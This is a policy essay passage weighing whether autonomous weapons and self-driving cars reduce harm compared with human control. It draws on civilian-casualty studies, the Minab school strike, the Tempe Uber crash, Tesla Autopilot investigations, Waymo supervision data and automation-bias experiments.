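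Yet in September 2015 the same coalition bombed two family houses in Mosul that it had identified as a car-bomb factory. It killed four members of the Razzo family and published video of the bombing as an example of a successful strike.

Ronald Arkin's case for machines rests largely on their lack of fear and anger. It applies well to soldiers at a checkpoint, but much less to a planner in Qatar, who is in no danger and can consult lawyers in the next room. An army that wants to replace infantry patrols with hunting drones should compare the drones with patrols, since patrols would otherwise do the job. It cannot use the patrols' errors to justify replacing the planner's targeting cell.

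### Misidentification

Before 2009, US commanders in Afghanistan mostly believed that civilians died because they were close to real targets. They introduced measures to prevent such deaths, but civilian harm kept rising. CNA analysed the incidents and found that in about half of them, troops had mistaken civilians for the enemy and attacked them. Commanders then revised their guidance on air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski.

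Some of these misidentifications begin with a person who looks or behaves like a fighter. Others begin with a correct identification. A drone operator following a fighter's car through traffic may lose it and unknowingly pick up a similar car with a family inside, and a more accurate missile would not prevent that mistake.

CNA has now studied about 2,000 incidents, and CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts their causes into 12 pathways. Lewis and Ilachinski looked for the ones that AI could plausibly interrupt, and proposed four kinds of alert as a start:

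- that someone has moved into the area around the target, which operators often miss because they zoom in just before they fire
- that something has changed since the collateral damage estimation, the procedure for predicting civilian harm before a strike, such as extra cars outside a building
- that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the operator was following
- that a red cross, a red crescent or another protected symbol is visible

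Each alert would go to a human operator or the chain of command. The Australian military had field-tested the recognition of protected symbols, but the other uses were still proposals when Lewis and Ilachinski wrote. So their work shows where machines could help, but not how many lives they would save. They also doubted that militaries would try, because they had not seen any seek out new equipment to protect civilians. They noted that nobody uses the actual results of strikes to correct the models behind collateral damage estimates.

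### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. A letter from US senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children.

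The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late September, so the known findings come from officials who spoke to journalists. In March The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary conclusion that the school building had once been part of the Iranian naval base next door, which US forces were attacking, and that officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

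Several people or systems could have caught the mistake. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. The school also had its own website, which Reuters documents in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The Pentagon's target-development software warned users to recheck old intelligence, but three sources told CNN that officials ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

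The role of AI is harder to establish. The fullest available summary of Bloomberg's reporting on the investigation is in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Staff used the Pentagon's Maven system to do in minutes targeting work that had once taken hours, and some of them expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not flag the school. The newsletter's headline is misleading because the investigators also blamed the old data and deep cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and none reviewed the site. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data, and has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed.

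People decided to attack, so the Minab strike was a human error, and it counts strongly against treating a targeting cell as a nearly perfect benchmark. It is weak evidence for replacing people, because an autonomous missile with the same coordinates would have hit the same school. A missile that recognised a playground and broke off its attack might have spared the children, but so might a planner who saw the playground in a recent satellite image or obeyed the warning to check.

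### How often do human strikes kill civilians?

Claiming that an autonomous weapon kills fewer civilians than people do requires knowing how many civilians people kill. For the air war in Iraq, the official figure and the best independent estimate differ by a factor of 31.

Khan and Gopal spent 18 months on their survey. For their main sample, they visited all 103 sites that air strikes had hit in three areas under ISIS control: the centre of a small town, the centre of a larger one called Qaiyara, and a crowded district of Mosul. They interviewed witnesses, dug for bomb fragments, compared satellite images and mapped the houses where ISIS members had lived. They then gave the coordinates to US Air Force analysts, who checked them against the coalition's log.

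Thirty of the sites lay within 50 metres of a strike in the log, and six of those strikes had together killed at least 21 civilians. Widening the limit to 600 metres increased the sample to 65 strikes, 15 of which had together killed at least 54 civilians. Either way, about one strike in five had killed civilians. The coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157.

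With only 30 strikes, the 95% confidence interval for the surveyed rate runs from 8% to 39%, but even the lower end is 12 times the official rate. A better reason for caution is that Khan and Gopal surveyed towns and a city, whereas the official figure covers all of Iraq, presumably including attacks on isolated positions with no civilians nearby. So the true national rate may be below one in five. But they also left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths of the war.

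The comparison is fairer for Qaiyara, because both counts cover roughly the same place. The coalition acknowledged one civilian death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force acknowledged none. Khan and Gopal found that 13 of 40 air strikes in the town centre killed 43 civilians.

Now suppose that an autonomous weapon kills civilians in one strike in 20. The number of deadly strikes in a campaign of 14,000 would be:

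| Who decides, and whose count | Share of strikes that kill civilians | Deadly strikes in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People, by the coalition's count | 1 in 157 | 89 |
| The autonomous weapon | 1 in 20 | 700 |
| People, by Khan and Gopal's rate | 1 in 5 | 2,800 |

The weapon looks almost eight times as dangerous as people if we use the official count, but four times as safe if we use the survey. If the survey is closer to the truth, a general who trusted the official count would reject a weapon that could prevent 2,100 deadly strikes.

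The opposite mistake is just as easy. If an army recorded a weapon's deadly strikes as poorly as the coalition recorded its own, and the manufacturer compared the resulting rate with Khan and Gopal's rate for people, a weapon as dangerous as people would seem 31 times safer. Investigators have to count the weapon's victims and the soldiers' by the same method, preferably by visiting the strike sites.

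These figures also include lawful strikes, because an attack on a real target can kill a bystander without breaking the rules of war. Khan and Gopal found no ISIS target nearby in about half of the strikes that killed civilians. If all of those were wrongful engagements, the human rate was roughly one in ten strikes. CNA similarly found that misidentification was behind about half the incidents in Afghanistan, although the two studies used different methods in different wars.

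### Who counts as a civilian

The coalition at first recorded the four dead members of the Razzo family as ISIS. An internal assessment in October 2015 concluded that the strike had probably killed civilians, but the coalition left it out of the public tally for more than a year, which a spokesman called "an administrative oversight". If an army assumes that everyone it attacks is a fighter until someone proves otherwise, its records will show very few of its mistakes. A classifier trained on such records would learn to repeat the mistakes, and would score well when tested against those records.

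The 43 dead in Qaiyara were 19 men, eight women and 16 children, so recording every man as a fighter would have reduced the recorded civilian toll to 24. Some cases are also difficult in principle, because the law of war withdraws civilians' protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and people disagree about whether that covers a man who drives supplies for an armed group.

Many deaths are never investigated. A strike in Qaiyara killed two children, aged eight and five, hiding under a staircase. Their neighbours knew, but no public database recorded the deaths and the coalition did not look into them. Coalition investigators rarely visited the sites of strikes and relied mostly on aerial video, which shows a collapsed roof but not who was under it. They dismissed reports about an electrical substation in Mosul for lack of evidence, although Khan and Gopal established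 that at least 18 civilians had died there and videos of wounded children were on YouTube.

The US military counted 1,417 civilians killed by air strikes in its campaign in Iraq and Syria. The New York Times analysed the Pentagon's own files on civilian casualties and found that officials had dismissed many allegations with hardly any evaluation. Its reporters on the ground found hundreds of deaths the military had not counted.

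A rate based on strikes that kill anyone also ignores how many people each strike kills. The strike on the school in Minab, which killed at least 157 people, would count the same as a missile that killed a single passer-by. A weapon that rarely errs but sometimes destroys a building full of people could have a lower rate and still kill more people.

Deaths are only part of the harm. Basim Razzo survived the attack on his house with a shattered hip, and lost his home, his savings and his job. Air strikes in Khan and Gopal's sample also hit a water-treatment plant and the substation. People can fall ill or die months later because they have no clean water or the hospital has no power, and neither the official count nor the survey includes them. A drone with a small charge would probably do much less of this damage than a large bomb, even if it killed the wrong person equally often, so counting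 only direct deaths could make the drone look worse than it is.

### What would the army do without the machine?

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the machine. This is fairly easy to identify for a self-driving taxi, because the passenger would probably have driven, taken another taxi or stayed at home. A commander in war has more options, and they differ far more in how many civilians they kill.

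Suppose that 100 enemy mortar teams are firing from the edges of villages. If the army leaves them alone, their shells will kill 30 civilians. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that the army would destroy 50 teams with unguided shells, 80 with drones, and 70 with drones whose pilots sometimes heed a machine's warning and hold their fire.

| Option | Civilians the army kills | Civilians the remaining mortars kill | Total |
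|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided shells | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Remotely piloted drones | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Autonomous drones | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Piloted drones with machine warnings | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| No attack | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Autonomous drones save 59 lives compared with shells but only two compared with piloted drones, and pilots who receive warnings do slightly better still. A manufacturer could truthfully say that its weapon kills far fewer civilians than artillery. That would be a good argument for drones, but no argument for removing the pilot. The number of lives that a human-control mandate costs is

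deaths with human control − deaths with the autonomous weapon

where the first term is for the human-controlled option that the army would actually use. If that option is a piloted drone with warnings, the result is 15 − 16 = −1, and the mandate costs no lives at all.

Civilians can still come to harm when the army holds fire, as the last row shows. But if the target were a fighter asleep at home who threatened no civilians, the remaining harm would be zero and holding fire would be safest for them. Adding the columns also treats a civilian the army kills the same as one the enemy kills, which many people would reject.

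A machine has to make fewer errors than a soldier to replace one, but it can be a useful check on the soldier even if it makes more, as long as its errors are different. Suppose a soldier would wrongly attack two people in 100 engagements, and a machine acting alone would wrongly attack three. If the machine objects to one of the soldier's two mistakes and the soldier listens, only one wrongful attack remains. The machine will also sometimes object to a lawful attack, and some enemies will escape. Minab shows that people can also ignore the warnings, so a fair comparison has to use the rate at which real operators heed them.

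This combination seems to do less well on the road. Drivers of recent cars already have automatic braking and other assistance, yet Waymo's safety record is still much better than theirs. A driver has to pay attention every second, but a drone pilot who is unsure about a man in a field can often circle for another minute, as the helicopter crew did. That is enough time for a machine to flag a reason for doubt and for a person to consider it.

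### Jamming and speed

Jamming can change which option is best. If the enemy jams the radio links so heavily that only a fifth of the piloted drones get through, drones with warnings destroy 14 of the 100 mortar teams. The drones kill about one civilian and the remaining teams kill about 26, so total civilian deaths rise from 15 to 27. With autonomous drones, which need no link, the total stays at 16, so the mandate now results in about 11 more civilian deaths.

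A human-control mandate may lead to many more civilian deaths, because a commander under fire will not necessarily choose the permitted option that is safest for civilians. If autonomous drones are banned and piloted ones keep crashing, the commander may turn to artillery, which the mandate would allow because a person aims it. The total would then be 75. The analogy with cars is strongest in this case, because a rule meant to protect civilians leads an army to use a cruder weapon.

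The case holds only if there is no better way around the jamming. Russian and Ukrainian forces both fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, though the cable limits the range and can snag or break. With an ordinary radio drone, the pilot can choose the target while the link still works and let the drone steer itself over the last kilometre, as some Ukrainian drones do. A human still chooses the target, but can no longer call off the attack if a child runs into the road. Neither method helps if the army wants a drone to cross the front and, after losing contact, search for people no one has yet seen. For that mission, the alternatives are a different weapon, a later attack or no attack.

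Speed rules out human approval only in some cases. If a person had to approve each shot from a Phalanx, the approval would often come too late, so the alternative to automatic fire would be a hit on the ship. Requiring approval would probably lead to more sailors' deaths and save few civilians, if any. A drone hunting a target over a village rarely has to fire that quickly. Waiting for someone to look again may let the target disappear behind a house, which is a military loss, but the drone is in no danger that would justify firing sooner.

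## Does a human supervisor prevent errors or add them?

A law that requires human control often leads to a person watching a machine instead of doing the job. That supervisor can prevent many errors if they are alert and well trained and have time to think, but few if they are bored, hurried or too trusting. A supervisor like that can even make things worse, because other people drop their own precautions when they believe someone is watching.

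### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising a machine is harder than it looks, using examples mostly from industrial plants. Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person, including rare emergencies. By the time an emergency comes, the person is out of practice and doesn't know what the process has been doing. People who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who has to act within seconds can't do that.

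Even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. Making the supervisor keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

These problems get worse as the machine improves, because the supervisor of a machine that rarely fails gets less practice and has less reason to watch it. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training people. She also noticed that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then ask a person to check those decisions, which she called an impossible task. Three decades later, the review *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

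Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment. Handover time is how long a person needs to understand the situation and take control after a machine fails or asks for help.

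### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera inside it.

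| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software relabels her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle, and never predicts that she will enter the car's lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | The software places her partly in the lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
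| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Whenever the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms and relied on the operator to act in a real emergency. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

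The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, probably enough to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Yet she could respond when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after an alert that the automated system was disengaging. In the final emergency, the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

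Uber had also weakened the other safeguards. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking, which Uber had switched off because its radar might interfere with Uber's. When a British research centre repeated the crash with a dummy and the same model of car, the Volvo's braking avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before Herzberg's death, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's supervisors rarely watched the videos from inside the cars.

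The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Having an operator may even have made the car more dangerous, because without one Uber could hardly have justified testing a car that delayed braking in an emergency. The crash is weaker evidence for Bainbridge's point about vigilance, since it doesn't show an operator trying to watch the road and failing. But boredom probably contributed, as Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB regards long distraction as a typical result of trusting a machine too much.

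### Tesla's Autopilot

Millions of ordinary drivers have a similar job. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant, or the evidence was unclear, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In the largest remaining group, 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those crashes killed a total of 14 people.

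For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes and for less than two seconds in only eight. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA wrote of a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The design also discouraged drivers from helping to steer, because turning the wheel switched off the automatic steering. Rival systems let the driver steer briefly and then resumed. In another 55 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it while the cruise control kept the car moving. Sharing control with the machine created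 that error, since someone driving an ordinary car knows they have to steer.

The investigation shows how supervision fails but not how often. Its sample contains only crashes, so it leaves out every driver who noticed an Autopilot mistake and corrected it. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla doesn't learn of every crash.

Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023 because the controls might not keep drivers attentive. In September 2026, a Democratic member of Congress urged NHTSA to act against misuse of Autopilot and Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system (*House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, Claims Journal, 2026). Two months later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more deadly crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly in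 use.

Level 3 cars allow the driver to look away but may ask them to take over again. Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW have offered such systems on a few models for motorway driving. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, the driver normally gets at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. That is much longer than the alert in Tempe allowed, but it doesn't help with sudden hazards. In 90 of the 109 Autopilot crashes, the hazard was visible for less than ten seconds, so a Level 3 car would have had to handle most of those hazards without the driver's help.

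Robotaxi companies increasingly operate without handing control to a human driver. Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin in September 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

### Test drivers who prevented crashes

Waymo's test drivers show that supervision can work. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a trained operator at the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, the researchers, all Waymo employees, simulated what the car would have done by itself.

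Of the 47 contacts with other vehicles or people, 20 really happened and 27 happened only in the simulation. The operators therefore seem to have prevented 57% of the contacts, and they reduced the severity of two others. They also prevented or softened five of the eight most serious crashes, those violent enough to set off an airbag.

The operators clearly prevented some real crashes, although many of the contacts were trivial. Schwall and colleagues expected no injury in 30 of the 47, and in a few, a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into a stationary car. A simulation also cannot establish exactly how other drivers would have reacted.

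Waymo chose supervisors with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and continually checked them for drowsiness. Uber had cameras in its cars too, but hardly anyone watched the recordings. Good supervision evidently depends on the organisation monitoring its supervisors.

Staying alert also becomes harder as the software improves. The operators prevented one contact about every 226,000 miles. At an average of 30 mph, a full-time operator would do so about once every four years, or about once in a 40-year career if the software became ten times safer. Few people could stay alert for something so rare, and a company would have good reason to ask whether the operator was still useful.

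### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Military crews have both trusted machines that were wrong and disregarded machines that were right. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had labelled one, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other, an American F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the crew that shot it down had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It blamed overly broad criteria for recognising missiles, a failure of the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly, and training that didn't prepare the crew for false alarms. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, to which a habit of relying on the automatic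 settings contributed.

Automation bias only partly explains why the crew fired. They believed a missile was coming straight at them, so doubting the machine meant risking their lives. In that position, even people who trust a machine the right amount might fire on weak evidence.

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded good data from the ship's Aegis combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation supports the more limited claim that Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while members of the crew reported a descending aircraft with a military one.

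A machine that acted only on the recorded data might have held its fire, but so might a crew whose screens plainly showed that the aircraft was climbing. The disaster is a strong argument for better displays and calmer procedures, but only a weak one for removing the crew, since Patriot crews might have saved three lives in 2003 by doubting their system.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice from a machine in a simple military task. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, an aircraft on a screen and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether it was friendly or an enemy. Most participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

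People with the least background in AI had a 20% predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much and that more knowledge corrects this.

The differences are small, though, and changing an answer after taking advice was often sensible, because the average participant got only 2.65 of five practice questions right, barely better than chance.

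In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for the comparison group. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had been through extensive testing as when testing was still under way. Training may explain these results, but the cadets also knew more about AI and were much better at the task to begin with.

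Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust. The number of trials behind it roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with an AI adviser, so it seems to include trials in which people were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

Neither experiment recreates the hardest part of a supervisor's job, which is catching a rare mistake by a machine that is usually right. Each participant judged only ten aircraft, nobody's life was at risk, and the advice was wrong about half the time, which gave people good reason to stay suspicious. A targeting officer may see a machine get hundreds of cases right before it makes a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people wrongly relied on consistently accurate machines more often than on erratic ones.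 *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes that time pressure can also make military oversight more formal than meaningful. The cadets' results suggest that training can help, but they probably understate how often tired officers would accept a wrong target from a usually accurate machine.

### More autonomy or more control?

All this counts against nominal supervision, in which a person is present but has little chance of catching an error. Israeli officers reportedly checked targets from the Lavender system for only seconds, which would be an extreme case, though Kahn and colleagues think the reports were probably wrong. An army can avoid nominal supervision by removing the supervisor or by giving the supervisor more time, information and authority.

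A supervisor's failure is no evidence that the machine would do well alone. Uber's car would still have killed Herzberg without the operator, but an attentive driver or the Volvo's built-in emergency braking would probably have saved her. Waymo had much better grounds for removing its drivers than any army has for removing the operator of a drone that finds and attacks people. For now, the failures of supervision therefore support fuller human control of such weapons more than they support autonomy.

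A supervisor who can only veto attacks cannot directly cause a wrongful one, whereas a driver who grabs the wheel can cause a crash. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrongly. A careful supervisor might stop ten of those 20 attacks and a careless one might stop only one, but neither would add to the 20.

The harm comes from other people relying on the reviewer. If the developers let the machine propose more doubtful targets because they assume someone will check them, 40 of the 1,000 might be wrong. The careful reviewer would stop 20 of those, leaving 20 wrongful attacks, the same number as with the stricter machine and no reviewer. The careless one would leave about 38, almost twice as many. Uber made the same kind of mistake when it counted on its operator to do the emergency braking.

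Fuller control takes time and staff. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Pentagon's Maven system needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people each worked 12 hours a day and had to handle 1,000 targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time, including the legal check and the estimate of civilian harm. That is much longer than a few seconds, but probably too short to discover that a building on an old military site is now a school.

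The order of work also matters. In the experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, which forced them to look at the aircraft. An officer who reviews a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. An army could hide the machine's label until the officer has judged the image, at least for a sample of targets. The alerts that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed avoid the problem of boredom because the machine does the monitoring.

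### When stopping is safe

How much a supervisor's speed matters depends partly on what the machine can do while it waits. Bainbridge recommended that a system shut itself down automatically if this is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot do that, so a person or an automatic system has to keep it under control. If a failure can become a disaster within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the possible damage is unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the system.

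Waymo's remote helpers have an easy job by this standard, because the car can stop while it waits for their answer. A slow reply usually only delays the passengers and the traffic behind. But stopping is not always safe. A Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while it was pulling over.

A Phalanx or Patriot cannot safely wait while a missile approaches, and the Patriot crew had one minute, which was too little time to check much. If people cannot respond in time, the practical safeguards are a better classifier, reliable identification of friendly aircraft, and limits on where and when the weapon can fire by itself.

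A hunting drone is usually closer to Waymo's taxi, because it can circle, fly home or land in an empty field if its operator is distracted or the software is unsure. A commander can make holding fire the default by requiring approval for every attack. If nobody answers, the drone then does not attack, whereas a drone that attacks unless someone objects would go ahead. Holding fire can still get soldiers killed if they are under attack and waiting for the drone's help. But the operator is not in danger in that case, and so may still judge the target more calmly than the troops do.

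## Do safer machines lead to more driving and more strikes?

The argument's third premise, that fewer errors per act mean fewer deaths overall, depends on how people respond to a safer machine. Driverless cars would have to add an enormous amount of travel to cancel Waymo's safety gains. Armies face fewer limits on increasing their strikes. In Gaza, the list of people whom the Israeli army might bomb at home reportedly grew from dozens to tens of thousands after the army began using software to find them.

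### The break-even point

Total harm is the number of acts multiplied by the harm per act:

H = N × h

Suppose a machine reduces the harm per act by a share r, so that each act now does h × (1 − r). Total harm is back where it started once the number of acts has grown to

1 / (1 − r)

times its old level.

| Reduction in harm per act | Growth in the number of acts that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% (the early driverless car in RAND's scenario) | 1.1 times |
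| 50% | 2 times |
| 68% (Waymo's reportable crashes, according to IIHS) | 3.1 times |
| 82% (injury crashes, according to Waymo) | 5.6 times |
| 95% (serious-injury crashes, according to Waymo) | 20 times |

Waymo's safety page says that travel would have to rise "by over 80%" before Waymo caused a net increase in crashes, but this understates the rise needed. If all driving became as safe as Waymo's and travel rose by 80%, there would still be about 68% fewer injury crashes than before. Travel would have to rise by about 460% to bring injury crashes back to their earlier number.

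The calculation assumes that driverless miles replace human driving. A driverless taxi ride that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have taken, prevents no human crash and adds a small risk. At Waymo's current crash rate, its taxis would increase injury crashes only if less than about 18% of their miles replaced human driving.

Miles driven without passengers also reduce the safety margin. In the IIHS study, nearly half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside. If about half of all Waymo miles were empty, each passenger mile would require two miles of driving, and the reduction in injury crashes per passenger mile would be about 64% instead of 82%. The 64% figure is right for a passenger who would otherwise have driven, but it understates the reduction for one who would have taken an ordinary taxi, since taxis also drive empty miles.

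### Risk compensation

People sometimes cancel out a safety gain by taking more risk, which researchers call risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), a study of US rules that required seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars. He found that the rules had not reduced road deaths, although engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died, as one would expect if better-protected drivers took less care.

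Later research has mostly found that riskier driving cancels only part of a safety gain, and sometimes none of it. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat belt laws and found that belts saved lives overall, though fewer than the government had estimated. Their data did not support the idea that belts encourage careless driving. In a trial with taxis in Munich, however, observers found that drivers with antilock brakes drove more aggressively than drivers without them, and the two groups crashed about equally often. One plausible reason for the difference is that a driver feels better brakes at every stop but soon forgets about a seat belt.

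Partial compensation still leaves a benefit. If a device halves the deaths per crash and drivers respond by crashing 20% more often, deaths fall by 40% instead of 50%. Compensation was clearly incomplete over the long run, because the US death rate per mile fell substantially as cars improved.

A passenger in a driverless taxi can do little to compensate in this way, because the software controls the speed and the distance to the car ahead. The company could program its cars to drive more assertively, and pedestrians might step into the road more readily once they expect every car to stop. Waymo's crash rate reflects any such changes so far, but not extra travel, because it is measured per mile.

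### Do driverless cars add travel?

Few households own a car that can run errands by itself, so researchers at the University of California used chauffeurs to simulate one. In a 2018 study led by Mustapha Harb, 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area had a free chauffeur for a week and could send the car out without them. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%. A larger study of 43 households around Sacramento found an increase of 60%, more than half of it from trips with no member of the household in the car.

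Both figures probably overstate the long-run effect, because the service was free and new. Even with 83% more travel, there would be about 67% fewer injury crashes if the cars were as safe as Waymo's. Cars only 40% safer than human drivers would increase crashes by about 10%, and RAND's early car, which is 10% safer, would increase them by 65%. Extra travel is therefore a weak objection to Waymo's cars, though it is a serious one to driverless cars with much smaller safety gains.

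The chauffeur studies simulate owning a private driverless car, whereas a taxi passenger pays for every trip. Waymo cites several studies in which shared driverless cars greatly reduce total travel. A fleet can reduce travel if strangers ride together, but it adds miles if each passenger rides alone and the car then drives empty to the next one. Waymo describes its present service as comparable to human ride-hailing, so the studies it cites are better evidence about a possible future than about its current effect.

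### Public support for starting wars

A safer weapon could lead to more killing if leaders start wars more readily, commanders strike more often within a war, or planners accept targets they once thought not worth the risk. Most experiments test the initial decision to use force, and they vary the danger to a country's own troops, not to civilians.

Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, gave more than 3,000 Americans a mock news story about a planned US attack in Yemen. They varied the attack's method (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and its purpose, such as killing terrorists or stopping a massacre. They told readers of the drone versions that no American military personnel would be at risk.

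Participants supported drone strikes more than ground troops whatever the purpose, and more than piloted aircraft except in a humanitarian intervention. But the differences were small. The average answer always lay between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove", and replacing ground troops with drones changed support by about as much as support differed between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones might tip a closely divided public towards war, but that an unpopular war would probably stay unpopular.

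Even this small effect may come partly from the experiment's design. People who read that their government has chosen drones may draw conclusions about the conflict from that choice. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three new versions in which participants believed the weather had determined the method, and support for drones and for ground troops no longer differed.

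These results are evidence against the fear that drones will make voters much keener on war. They are weaker evidence about leaders, who can order small attacks without asking voters.

Walsh and Schulzke also argue that making drones autonomous would not change casualty calculations any further, because the pilot of a remote drone is already out of danger. This is true when remote drones work. But if jamming stops them, the alternative to an autonomous drone may be to send soldiers, and a leader who can avoid sending them may be more willing to attack.

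### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Drones may also make it easier to stop a confrontation from growing into a war. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) opens with these two cases and then tests the difference under controlled conditions.

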